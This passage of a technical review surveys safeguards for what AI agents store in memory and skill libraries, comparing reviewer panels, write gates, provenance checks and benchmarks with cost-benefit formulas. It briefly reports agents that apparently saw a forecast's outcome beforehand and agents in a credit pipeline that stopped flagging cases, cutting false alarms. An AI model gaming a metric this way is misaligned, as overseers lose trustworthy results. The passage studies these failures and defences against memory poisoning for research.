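Some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was also high (0.44) on a benchmark of paired responses with fixed right answers. People's errors overlap too, though less. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences were equivalent to four to six independent labellers.

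Choosing models from different companies helps only to a limited extent. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations checked product data for online shops. The correlation there was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt. Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

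A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written independently at two universities from the same specification, and ran each on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.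 Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Language models probably have more in common than those programmers did, because much of their training text is the same.

### Reviewers with different evidence

Defenders of model review can reply that these studies gave every judge the same text, so anything misleading in it could mislead them all. A reviewer that can rerun a test, open the file or look up the current policy has evidence the other judges haven't seen. EDV's two reviewers don't have this advantage. They read the same four trajectories, half of which are their own work, and their prompt puts old lessons in the same field as the official rules. A false lesson already in memory could therefore mislead both reviewers.

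The formula can estimate how much a different kind of reviewer might add. Suppose one reviewer reads the trajectory and misses 30% of false lessons, another tests each lesson and misses 10%, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1. For unequal reviewers, p² becomes p₁p₂ and p(1 − p) becomes √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The share of false lessons that get past both reviewers would be 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.137, or about 4.4%, compared with 21.6% for two trajectory readers who each miss 30% and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.6. These inputs are invented, and the studies above don't show how far the correlation falls when reviewers have different evidence.

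The Eko experiment suggests why a reviewer with separate evidence should approve fewer false lessons. Two models reading Agent 7's log might both have approved its false rule about stacking blocks, but a reviewer with access to the simulated island could have tested it. FGSE likewise stored more harmful lessons when a model's judgment replaced the verifier. The evidence must be independent, though, because two documents that repeat the same report are no better than one.

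Running a trial of every lesson may take too long, but disagreement between reviewers can show which lessons to check. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. If EDV's pool did hold 125 lessons, its reviewers disagreed about 26 of them, and 14 of those were correct. A person who settled those 26 correctly would raise the number of correct lessons stored from 82 to 96 out of 100. The three false lessons that both reviewers approved would still be stored, because the person would check only the disagreements.

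## Learning where no cheap test exists

Anyone can test a lesson about stacking blocks by stacking some, but a lesson such as "clients prefer a report that opens with the recommendation" has no equivalent test. Research, advice, planning and writing produce many lessons like this, because the outcome may arrive months later, depend mostly on other things, or be a matter of taste. FGSE doesn't work for these lessons because it needs about 40 cases that a program can score.

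Automated research has this problem even when the work runs entirely on computers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. The survey also cites a report by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

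*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gives some idea of how much a missing verdict lowers an agent's performance. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes between attempts at eight physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. It succeeded in 73.8% of attempts when it could see the official result of each earlier attempt, and in 65.0% when it couldn't. Hiding the results made no difference overall on the four high-precision tasks, but lowered success from 95.0% to 77.5% on the other four. An agent can often see for itself that a plate isn't in the dishwasher, so a missing verdict may matter more for a strategy memo, where failure is harder to see.

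### Rubrics and partial checks

A program can still check parts of an open-ended task. For a research report, it can check whether each cited page exists, and a model can judge whether the page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats missing pages and unsupported claims as separate faults. It cites tests in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Super Research* (2026) adds a measure of how heavily a report relies on one source. A report can pass all these checks and still reach a bad conclusion.

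A rubric lists criteria for a model to score, which covers more of the task. *ARISE-RL* (2026) trains agents on research and travel planning with rubrics tied to what the agent's tools returned. It also runs the agent with and without memory. The model is trained to imitate its memory-guided behaviour only when memory raised the score. A write gate could similarly store a lesson only if it improves the rubric score.

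The agent may collect lessons about scoring well on the rubric rather than doing the task well. *EvoRubric* (2026) reduces this risk by adding new criteria as the model improves and retiring "saturated" ones, presumably those that nearly every answer now meets. But a model still writes and applies the criteria, so its blind spots affect both the work and the score.

### Why repetition is weak evidence

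When an agent can't test a claim, the obvious substitute is to check whether several sources agree on it. This works only if the sources gathered their information independently, and language models are poor at detecting when they didn't.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on news reports containing false claims about invented people. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when shown one report and 90% when shown three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. A note saying that the reprints came from a single wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero but had little effect on phi4 or Llama 3.2.

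Removing copied reports before the model sees them works better than warning the model about them. In a test with about 15,000 real articles, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from 57–67% to 9%. This also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

Reworded copies are harder to find. A detector that compares wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a model had rewritten. An agent's notes on a web page are usually a rewrite, so two notes from the same page may share few phrases, and only a record of what each agent read would show that they have the same source. Metales and colleagues also tried checking whether a later report named any new people or places. This check separated model rewrites from independent reports well, but recognised only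 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

Asking where the evidence first came from is more useful. A rubric in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) groups sources by their "evidence root". Two reporters who each interview witnesses to the same event are independent, but two articles that quote the same press release are not. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) also requires the models that relayed a claim to come from different families, for the same reason that reviewers from one family make a weak panel.

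### How GovMem decides what to store

GovMem, which Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, propose, applies this reasoning to lessons from several agents. It handles each candidate in four steps:

1. It gathers similar observations into one candidate, keeping a record of each observation's source, prompt, earlier events, environment and trust level.
2. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, and doesn't count them as separate votes.
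3. It searches for counterevidence and checks whether the observations fit the situations the lesson claims to cover.
4. It promotes the candidate to long-term memory, rejects it, or refers it to a person.

Suppose five agents plan business trips for a company, and each notes that visitors to a certain country need no visa for stays under 30 days. Three of them read the same travel blog. The fourth read a news site that had reprinted the blog, and the fifth read the first agent's notes. A program that counts observations finds five that support the claim, while one that counts distinct sources finds three (the blog, the news site and the first agent's notes). GovMem should find one independent source, because all five agents got the claim directly or indirectly from the blog.

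If the search for counterevidence finds nothing, GovMem would probably refer the note to a person, since one blog is weak evidence. If it finds a consulate notice saying that the exemption covers only tourists, it should reject the note. If the notice instead confirms the exemption for business travellers with EU passports, the lesson has a second, independent source. GovMem could then promote it, but only for travellers with those passports, because the original note would have misled anyone with a different one.

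### GovMem's results

Qi and colleagues first tested GovMem on synthetic records that included copied, outdated and planted claims. When the program stored whatever the agents repeated, 59.7% of the stored lessons were bad. When it counted distinct sources instead of repetitions, 62.5% were bad and half of the good lessons were lost. With GovMem, only 4.0% of the stored lessons were bad. It stored 96% of the good lessons and referred 15.1% of candidates to people. However, the benchmark supplies the signals that GovMem was designed to use.

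The second test used 120 human-labelled candidates from the researchers' own project. GovMem stored 31, of which one was bad (3.2%), compared with 37.1% of those stored by a rule based on distinct sources and scope. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues had held back from development, 11.1% of the lessons GovMem stored were bad. This must be the same single error, among nine stored lessons, so the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0 to 37.5%). GovMem referred 69.2% of the 120 candidates to people and directly stored only 45% of the good ones.

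The labelling rules also favour GovMem. Annotators could approve a candidate only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. If five agents copied a true but unverified claim from one page, it would count as a bad lesson, and a method that looks for copying would score well by rejecting it.

GovMem did much worse on outside material. Qi and colleagues extracted 361 candidates from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and had two people review 133 of them. These included 72 that GovMem's rule for dependent evidence would have stored and 11 that had passed an extra verification check. The reviewers approved none for automatic storage. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the verification check, and left 19 for further review.

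The 133 are not a typical sample, because the researchers chose them as high-impact cases and an earlier analysis had already flagged the 72 as suspicious, so the reasons for rejection are more informative than the count. Many candidates were standard test output, file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging, which the extraction step had presented as lessons. Checking where a claim came from doesn't help when the claim was never a reusable lesson.

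The exercise also shows the limits of referring cases to people, who still have to guess when they have no test. Before settling their differences, the two reviewers agreed on only 78 of the 133 candidates. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or keep it for review, and neither choice would have put a bad lesson into memory.

### Using a lesson before trusting it

Another substitute is to let the agent use a lesson immediately but treat it as provisional. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a system that does this. After an informative event, such as an error message, a small model writes the lesson as a hypothesis, stating when it applies and which observable effects would support or contradict it. The agent can use the lesson until the end of the current task.

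A second copy of the hypothesis goes into a store that the agent can't see. When the agent later takes an action that fits the hypothesis, the program sets the prediction before the action and then compares it with what happens. The task that produced the hypothesis never counts as evidence, and each later task counts at most once, so the agent can't keep confirming a hypothesis with the same task. The hypothesis enters long-term memory once at least two tasks support it and at least 67% of the verdicts are favourable.

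With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn completed 59.9% of tasks on a smaller version of WebArena and 84.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for the best competitor. Making the agent wait to use new lessons lowered success by 0.9 to 6.6 points across four settings, and keeping unhelpful lessons instead of removing them lowered it by 2.9 to 7.6 points. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version that stored lessons without the trial period, so the trial period's contribution is unknown. Useless lessons can also easily pass by luck. If an effect would occur half the time anyway, a useless lesson has a one in four chance of passing after two trials.

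The method works only when a program can observe a lesson's effects within the task. A writing agent could use it if a lesson came with a prediction of such an effect, for example that a client will send back fewer questions. Many lessons about strategy have no meaningful effect until much later.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasting is a useful test case because the outcome eventually shows whether a forecast was right, without anyone having to label it. In *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026), a forecast made at time s about the next H periods gets feedback only at s + H, so an agent that forecasts daily makes several more predictions before it can learn from the first. The agent has to record its reasons when it makes each forecast, or it won't know later which lesson to credit.

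Delay also makes repeated evidence less independent. If an agent forecasts the market on five consecutive days, each time for the following five days, all five forecasts cover the fifth day after the first one. If the market jumps that day, that one event may count as five confirmations of a lesson that predicts rises, much as five agents can repeat the same web page.

*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from outcomes by forecasting each event twice, once with advice from its memory and once without. After the event, the system raises the weight of the retrieved lessons if the advice improved the forecast and lowers it otherwise. Over ten weeks of forecasts, memory reduced the average error score from 0.19 to 0.14 with GPT-4.1-mini. With three other models, the improvement was only 3.0% to 4.5%.

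One of the paper's examples suggests that the agent sometimes saw the outcome before making its forecast. In a forecast of an American football game, the agent's search results "confirm the game conclusion", and its reasoning mentions a 33–31 victory. Live-Evo then credited the retrieved lessons with the better forecast. If the search did reveal the result, the lessons gained weight without good reason.

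### Retiring rules without deleting them

In markets, a rule can also stop working and later work again. An agent that keeps every rule will follow outdated ones, while an agent that deletes failed rules has to relearn them when conditions return. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove failed rules from the agent's prompt but keep their text and evidence in storage.

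The agent looks at a chart of 20 days of prices for one of five large technology stocks and predicts the next five days. After each batch of about 16 predictions, once the outcomes are known, a critic model compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules and notes which rules helped or hurt and under what conditions. A proposer then appends these notes to each rule's log and suggests new rules. It never edits an old rule, because the earlier evidence would no longer apply to the new wording. Finally, a curator reads the logs, retires rules with consistently bad records, and writes guidance on which rule to follow when two conflict and when to make no prediction.

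A log is better than a single score. Suppose a rule predicts a rebound after a steep fall, and it has been right three times out of nine. A curator who saw only the score might drop the rule. If the log shows that the rule was right in three of four volatile weeks and in none of five calm ones, the curator can propose a narrower rule for volatile weeks. If the market has been calm for a year, the curator can retire the rule and reconsider it when volatility returns.

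The agent learned from 2013–2016 data, and Cui and colleagues tested it on 2017 data. In the table, the Sharpe ratio measures return relative to its variability, and the last column gives the largest fall in the investments' value from a peak.

| What the agent received | Correct direction (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2 | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| All rules, without curation | 46.3 | −0.12 | 35.2 |
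| Rules scored and rewritten in place | 51.1 | 0.36 | 24.4 |
| Rules with logs, retirement and guidance | 56.5 | 1.00 | 13.0 |

The agent did worse with uncurated rules than with no memory, and better with full curation. Cui and colleagues ran each version five times on the same stocks and the same year, so the spread between runs doesn't measure luck in the market. A year has about 50 separate five-day periods, or 250 across five stocks. If all 250 outcomes were independent, the standard error of a measured accuracy would be about three points. But large technology stocks tend to move together. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for a panel of judges would count the five as about 1.7 independent stocks, and the error would be over five points, as large as the gain from curation. Some of this luck cancels out when comparing versions, because they all forecast the same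 weeks.

The comparison also lacks a forecaster that always predicts a rise, which would be hard to beat in what Cui and colleagues call a predominantly bullish period. Nor does it include a version that deletes its retired rules, so the results don't show the effect of keeping them. One mostly rising market gives old conditions few chances to return.

Evidence about individual rules must be even thinner. It takes about 780 independent outcomes, or 15 years of weekly results, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a rule that is right 55% of the time from a coin toss. The latest evidence cited for any rule comes from the seventh batch, so the whole library may be based on little more than a hundred predictions. The experiment is good evidence that many untested rules can hurt an agent, but weaker evidence that this method finds the right rules.

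### Caution and lost learning

Most of these safeguards reduce errors by storing less. Zhu and colleagues even told EDV's reviewers to accept no lessons rather than mediocre ones. Whether that is wise depends on how many good lessons the agent loses. The 120 labelled candidates in the GovMem study, 67 good and 53 bad, allow a comparison. The counts here and below are calculated from the study's reported rates.

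| Policy | Good lessons stored | Bad lessons stored | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every candidate | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Check distinct sources and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 decides | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| Refer every candidate with dependent evidence | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 |

If nobody reviews the referrals, GovMem loses 37 of the 67 good lessons. Compared with GPT-5.5's decisions, it avoids six bad lessons but loses 35 good ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a bad lesson is nearly six times the benefit of a good one. If people review every referral and judge correctly, GovMem takes 38 more reviews to avoid those six bad lessons. At half an hour per review, that is about three hours for each bad lesson avoided. The simple rule of referring anything with dependent evidence is nearly as safe as GovMem and takes 24 fewer reviews.

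The right balance therefore depends on the subject. A wrong lesson about how a client likes reports laid out leads to a little rewriting, so an agent can reasonably store such lessons as provisional and drop them if the client objects. A wrong lesson about drug doses or visa rules can do far more harm than a correct one does good, since a correct one only saves the agent from looking up the answer again. For those subjects, it makes sense to refuse to store lessons, or to require a person's approval, even if most of the refused lessons are true.

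Extra checks can also cause good lessons to be rejected. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes measuring this by asking a verifier to confirm two or four additional facts about a memory, all known to be true, while leaving the memory and its evidence unchanged. If the verifier then accepts fewer memories, the longer checklist is the cause. Anyone adding safeguards for lessons that can't be tested could run the same experiment before assuming that stricter checks are safer.

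## Measuring what safeguards prevent and cost

Every safeguard has drawbacks, which may be extra runs, delay, demands on a reviewer's time, or good lessons that the agent never gets to use. The last of the three questions that divide the proposals is whether the harm prevented outweighs these drawbacks, and few experiments measure both.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test of a safeguard would have:

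- the same agent, model and tasks with the safeguard and without it, plus a run with no memory to show whether the stored entries help at all;
- false entries that the researchers planted or labelled, so that they know what the safeguard should catch;
- enough later tasks that use those entries for the harm to appear;
- separate counts of the tasks the agent gains and the tasks it loses;
- the full cost in model calls, delay, review time and good lessons refused.

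Planting false entries in an agent's memory greatly reduces the number of runs a test needs. Suppose an agent retrieves a false lesson in 5% of its tasks, and the lesson lowers its success rate on those tasks from 70% to 50%. Its overall success rate then falls by only one point. By the formula for comparing a skill's success rates, detecting that drop takes about 33,000 runs with the lesson and as many without it. Researchers who planted the lesson can test only the tasks that retrieve it, which takes about 93 runs with it and 93 without. Comparing how often methods store harmful lessons also takes many samples. For example, telling 3.6% from 7.9%, the rates for FGSE and its competitor ACE in *When Should Agents Remember?*, takes about 460 stored lessons from each method.

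*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows why the counts must be separate. The agents in its experiment flag cases in a credit pipeline and propose changes to the program that runs them. Without a gate, they adopted 309 changes that increased the error rate on validation data. In one setting, they missed an average of 79.7% of the cases they should have flagged. Their false alarm rate fell to that of an ideal system because they had mostly stopped flagging anything. With a gate that measured the effect of each change, they adopted 144 changes, none of them harmful, which is consistent with a true rate of harmful changes of up to about 2%.

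*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) follows much of this design in a benchmark called MERIT. In one session a simulated user states a fact, such as the size of an agreed refund, and sometimes revises it in another. In a later session the agent has to act on the fact. A program checks that nothing in the later session reveals the answer, and agents without memory completed none of these tasks. The researchers also had to stop counting tasks that were already done when the later session began, because some agents had paid the refund too early, which made that session look like a success.

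Mishra and Mishra then planted outdated records at a rate of 30% in the customer-service tasks. The success rate fell by 25 points for an agent whose memory combined a store of facts with a search of past sessions. It fell by 20 points for an agent with only the store of facts, though that drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also recorded the cost of every memory operation. A session cost about 0.05 cents without memory, 0.07 cents with the store of facts and 0.13 cents with full transcripts of earlier sessions. The 23,440 sessions in the main experiments cost $42.57 in total, so money is seldom a good reason to skip such tests.

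A safeguard's benefit is hard to measure when the agent already succeeds at nearly every task. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software passed 87% of 158 tasks unaided, so the researchers built a harder split of the tasks. On the split's 40 test tasks, two rounds of lessons raised the average pass rate over five runs from 66% to 80%, and the gate rejected a third round. The researchers also saved the records of 24 failed tasks and ran them through the lesson-writing step with each gate on and off. Because the candidate lessons came from the same records each time, any difference is more likely to come from the gate.

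A test should also continue after the program deletes a false entry, because lessons derived from it may remain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Shang and others in which an agent repeatedly wrote new skills from its own attempts. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants too recovered more, but not all of it. This second step relied on perfect knowledge of how the skills were derived from one another, which a real agent would have only if it kept dependency records.

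### How skills break tasks that already worked

Most studies of skills report the average change in success rate. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) splits that average into gains and regressions. A gain is a task the agent fails without skills and passes with them, and a regression is the reverse. The change in success rate is gains minus regressions, divided by the number of tasks, so a library that fixes 10 tasks and breaks 2 has the same average effect as one that fixes 30 and breaks 22.

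The study used 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, with three combinations of a model and the program that runs it. For each combination, it built one skill library with each of three skill-writing tools. Across the 18 comparisons with an agent without skills, there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library broke at least two tasks. On the Treasury questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the library with the fewest gains had the best overall result.

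| Library (Sonnet 4.6, Treasury questions) | Gains | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tool | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama's tool | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| OpenAI's tool | 12 | 7 | +5 |

The finding that regressions cancelled 59% of the gains probably overstates the harm that skills do, because Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition and an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent passes a task with probability p whether or not it has skills, the task will appear as a gain with probability p(1 − p) and as a regression with the same probability. On average, luck therefore adds equally to both counts and leaves the net effect unchanged. If luck produced 200 of the gains and 200 of the regressions, the skills would have fixed 353 tasks and broken 124, and regressions would have cancelled 35% of the gains. Running the agent twice without skills would have measured how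 often results change by luck. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the 18 net effects were statistically significant, all with Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

The grading also adds false regressions. In one spreadsheet task, the agent with skills wrote a correct formula using a function that the grading program couldn't calculate, and scored 0 out of 9. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to such faults.

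Tank and Nama compared the records of all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions. In 59 of them, the agent had followed a skill to the wrong input. For example, one question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and answered correctly. With skills, it followed a navigation procedure to the wrong figure, 949, and subtracted correctly from that. In another 14 cases, the agent never opened a skill, and Tank and Nama think the short skill descriptions in its prompt changed its behaviour. One author assigned all these labels. If the labels are right, a test that only stops the agent from opening skills will miss part of the harm, and it should include a run with the descriptions alone.

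The three tools also check skills differently, which allows a rough comparison of safeguards. Tank and Nama don't rank them, but adding up their counts over all six settings gives these totals:

| Check before a skill enters the library | Gains | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a skill only if test runs improved with it | 192 | 104 | +88 |
| The model criticises its own draft against a checklist | 184 | 104 | +80 |
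| Check only the structure of the files | 177 | 116 | +61 |

The library with test runs had 12 fewer regressions than the one with a structural check, but no fewer than the one with self-criticism. The gap of 12 is weak evidence that checking for improvement keeps out skills that break other tasks, because the libraries also differ in size and wording, and chance could easily produce a gap that large. FGSE's results without its counterexample probes also suggest that such a check helps.

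### When a write gate pays for itself

A write gate is a classifier. It sorts candidates into those to store and those to refuse, and makes both kinds of mistake. Let g be the share of candidates that are good, k the share of good ones that the gate keeps, and f the share of bad ones that it passes. Over its time in memory, a good entry brings a benefit b and a bad one does harm h. Checking a candidate costs c, in the same unit. Without a gate, the average value of a candidate is

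g × b − (1 − g) × h.

With the gate, it is

g × k × b − (1 − g) × f × h − c.

The gate is worth having when the second value is larger, which means that

(1 − g)(1 − f) × h > g(1 − k) × b + c.

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents. The right side is the benefit of the good entries it refuses, plus the cost of checking. In the test of EDV's two reviewers, 80% of the candidates were good, and the reviewers kept 82% of the good ones and passed 12% of the bad. Putting these in gives 0.176h > 0.144b + c, or

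h > 0.82b + 5.7c.

A gate like this is worth using if a bad entry does roughly as much harm as a good one does good and checking uses few resources. This also depends heavily on how many candidate entries are bad.

| Gate | Good candidates (%) | Good ones kept (%) | Bad ones passed (%) | Pays when h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDV's two reviewers | 80 | 82 | 12 | 0.82b + 5.7c |
| Same reviewers, worse candidates | 50 | 82 | 12 | 0.20b + 2.3c |
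| Same reviewers, better candidates | 95 | 82 | 12 | 3.9b + 23c |
| One reviewer | 80 | 88 | 32 | 0.71b + 7.4c |
| Lenient judge | 80 | 90 | 50 | 0.80b + 10c |
| Accurate test | 80 | 98 | 5 | 0.08b + 5.3c |

If a stronger model writes better lessons, an unchanged gate becomes harder to justify, because most of the lessons it refuses are good. The estimate that 12% of bad lessons pass the gate is uncertain, since it may rest on only 25 false lessons. This uncertainty matters less, because raising the estimate to 31%, the top of its confidence interval, moves the threshold only to about 1.0b + 7.2c.

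Each row of the table compares a gate with no gate, so the table can mislead about the value of adding a second reviewer. Adding one refuses another 6% of the good candidates and stops another 20% of the bad ones, which is worthwhile only if h exceeds 1.2b plus 25 times the cost of the second review.

Very few experiments measure h and b for the same agent, and two that allow a rough estimate give very different ratios. In the AppWorld test from *More Memory, Worse Agents*, correct skills raised success by 17 points and deliberately wrong ones lowered it by 3, so h was about 0.18b. At that ratio, a gate with EDV's error rates would do more harm than good even if checking used no resources. In EDV's own test on retail tasks, a false lesson lowered success by 15 points and a corrected one raised it by 10, so h was 1.5b. At that ratio, the gate does more good than harm if each check uses resources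 worth less than about 0.12b. Both tests were small, and the ratio probably varies by subject, as the example of drug doses and report layouts suggested.

An entry's benefit or harm grows each time the agent uses it, but the check happens only once. Suppose a good lesson saves two minutes per task, and a person takes 30 minutes to review each candidate and makes errors at EDV's rates. If the agent uses the lesson in 50 later tasks, b is 100 minutes, and the gate saves time overall only if a bad lesson wastes more than about 250 minutes, or five per task. With 500 uses, b is 1,000 minutes, and the gate saves time overall if a bad lesson wastes about as much time as a good one saves. Careful review therefore makes more sense for a library shared by a whole company than for one agent's notes on a short project.

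The formula also assumes that the agent proposes each candidate only once. An agent that keeps making the same mistake may propose the same false lesson again. If the reviews were independent, a lesson with a 12% chance of passing each review would have a 47% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Repeated attempts would also help a good lesson, which would have a 97% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. A program can reduce the problem by keeping a record of rejected claims and requiring new evidence before it reviews the same claim again.

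Safeguards also overlap. If a program monitors its entries and drops a bad one after ten uses instead of a hundred, h falls by 90%, and a gate for the same memory prevents much less than it would without monitoring. Adding up benefits measured in separate experiments would therefore overstate what the safeguards achieve together.

### The main results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons for each type of safeguard. A dash means the experiment didn't count harm separately from overall success. The cell then gives the change in success, if there is one.

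| Safeguard | Setting and models | Compared with | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSE, trial runs before storage | Agent benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.1 | ACE | Harmful stored lessons fell from 7.9% to 3.6% | 40 trial runs per candidate |
| EDV, review by two models | Draft lessons on customer service | Storing every draft | False lessons stored fell by 88% | 18% of correct lessons refused |
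| GovMem, independent sources | 120 labelled lessons | Storing every lesson | Bad lessons stored fell from 53 to 1 | 37 of 67 good lessons not stored directly, 83 referrals to people |
| Tether, dependency links | Software and similar registries, gpt-6-luna | Memory without links | Objects published with a faulty dependency fell from 61.9% to 0.3% | Checks per object rose from 0.27 to 0.63 |
| MemGuard, stored verdicts | WebArena, four models | Verdicts used only at storage | – (success up 1.1 to 6.4 points) | 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than no memory |
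| Looking up a warning's source | Business decisions, six models | Lookups chosen by the agent | Decisions at odds with the current record fell from 116 to 5 of 150 | One of two available lookups |
| Copilot, citation checks | Live product | No memory | – (merged changes up 7 points) | A few file reads per entry |
| Steward, edits to old skills | Simulated company services, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5 | Unchanged skills | – (success up 2.9 and 1.2 points) | 0.77 and 1.01 million tokens per task |
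| Anti-Persistence, no stored lessons | Three text benchmarks, three models | Stored lessons only | – (success up 10.9 points) | 9.3 model calls per task, down from 10.2 |
| Skills written by experts | SkillsBench, three models | Skills the agents wrote | – (success up 26 to 36 points) | At least 30 minutes of review per submission |

The safeguards can't be ranked from these rows, because the baselines and the kinds of harm differ. Copilot's row, for instance, combines the effect of the memory with the effect of checking it. The largest reductions in harm come from experiments where the researchers knew in advance which entries were false, and in the GovMem and Tether rows the researchers had also designed the test. Only the EDV and GovMem rows count good lessons that the safeguard refused. Tether's unnecessary withdrawals are a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues note that requiring another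 check on a sound object can hold it back when the budget for checks is tight.

### Benchmarks of memory errors

Most tests of memory ask questions at the end of a long conversation, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the system failed to store the fact, stored it wrongly, or found it and misread it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked each step separately in *HaluMem*. They wrote synthetic conversations averaging more than 1,500 turns per user and marked about 15,000 facts that a memory should store. GPT-4o then scored what several commercial and research systems had stored against these facts.

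The conversations also contain distractors, which are false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't confirm. A good memory should store the marked facts and ignore the distractors.

| System | Marked facts stored (%) | Distractors stored (%) | Later changes recorded correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 25.5 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3 | 44.3 | 24.5 |
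| Memobase | 14.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 55.1 | 62.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 48.2 | 16.4 |

Only MemOS stored a larger share of the true facts than of the distractors. By this comparison, the other systems were no better at choosing what to store than random selection. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because distractors are designed to resemble real facts. Mem0 scores 65% on a second measure, which gives half credit for partly stored facts and counts important ones more heavily. MemOS stored the most facts and the most distractors, while Memobase stored the fewest of both, which suggests that systems tend to become safer by storing less.

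When the systems failed to handle a changed fact, they had usually omitted the change. They recorded a wrong change in at most about 1% of cases, but Chen and colleagues point out that a system can't update a fact it never stored. In the same study, Mem0 took 2,768 minutes to process the conversations and 42 minutes to search its memory for the questions. A safeguard that runs when memories are written therefore adds to the slowest step, though a program can often run that step while nobody is waiting.

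HaluMem tests updates with conversations that state the change. *STALE* (2026) tests the harder case, in which a new observation makes an old memory invalid without mentioning that memory, much like the news about the revoked key in Tether's example.

### Which safeguards existing systems contain

Surveys of existing systems find many ways to store and retrieve memories but few to correct them. Wang and colleagues' survey on tracing what agents do rates seven memory systems, including Mem0, A-Mem and Reflexion. All seven at least partly support recording where an entry came from and tracking its retrieval. None fully supports handling conflicts between entries, detecting stale ones, or verifying an entry against its evidence. The systems that fully support conflict handling and verification are security tools that monitor the agent from outside, and they follow a memory's influence only during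 the current run. The survey covers works found by starting from 15 papers, and its ratings were not independently checked.

Li's survey of skill libraries grades the evidence for each safeguard. Checks before storage receive the highest grade, between A and B. An A requires several controlled experiments, or one clean experiment with independent support. The largest effect was in CoEvoSkills, whose pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the verifier. Regular upkeep gets a B. In one experiment, an agent passed 35.6% of travel-planning tasks when it merged and pruned its skills and 31.1% when it stopped. Without this upkeep, its library also grew to 4.5 times the size, and the share of it in use fell from 71% to 8%.

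The survey finds fewer figures on what skill libraries cost to run. Papers seldom report how often a system adds, repairs or deletes a skill per task or per dollar, and there is no standard measure of whether a repair corrected the fault. Agents can also use skills often without benefiting. On one benchmark, Kimi K2.5 used skills in about 67% of cases and gained 0.6 points, while GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6 points.

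### Current models, long use and replication

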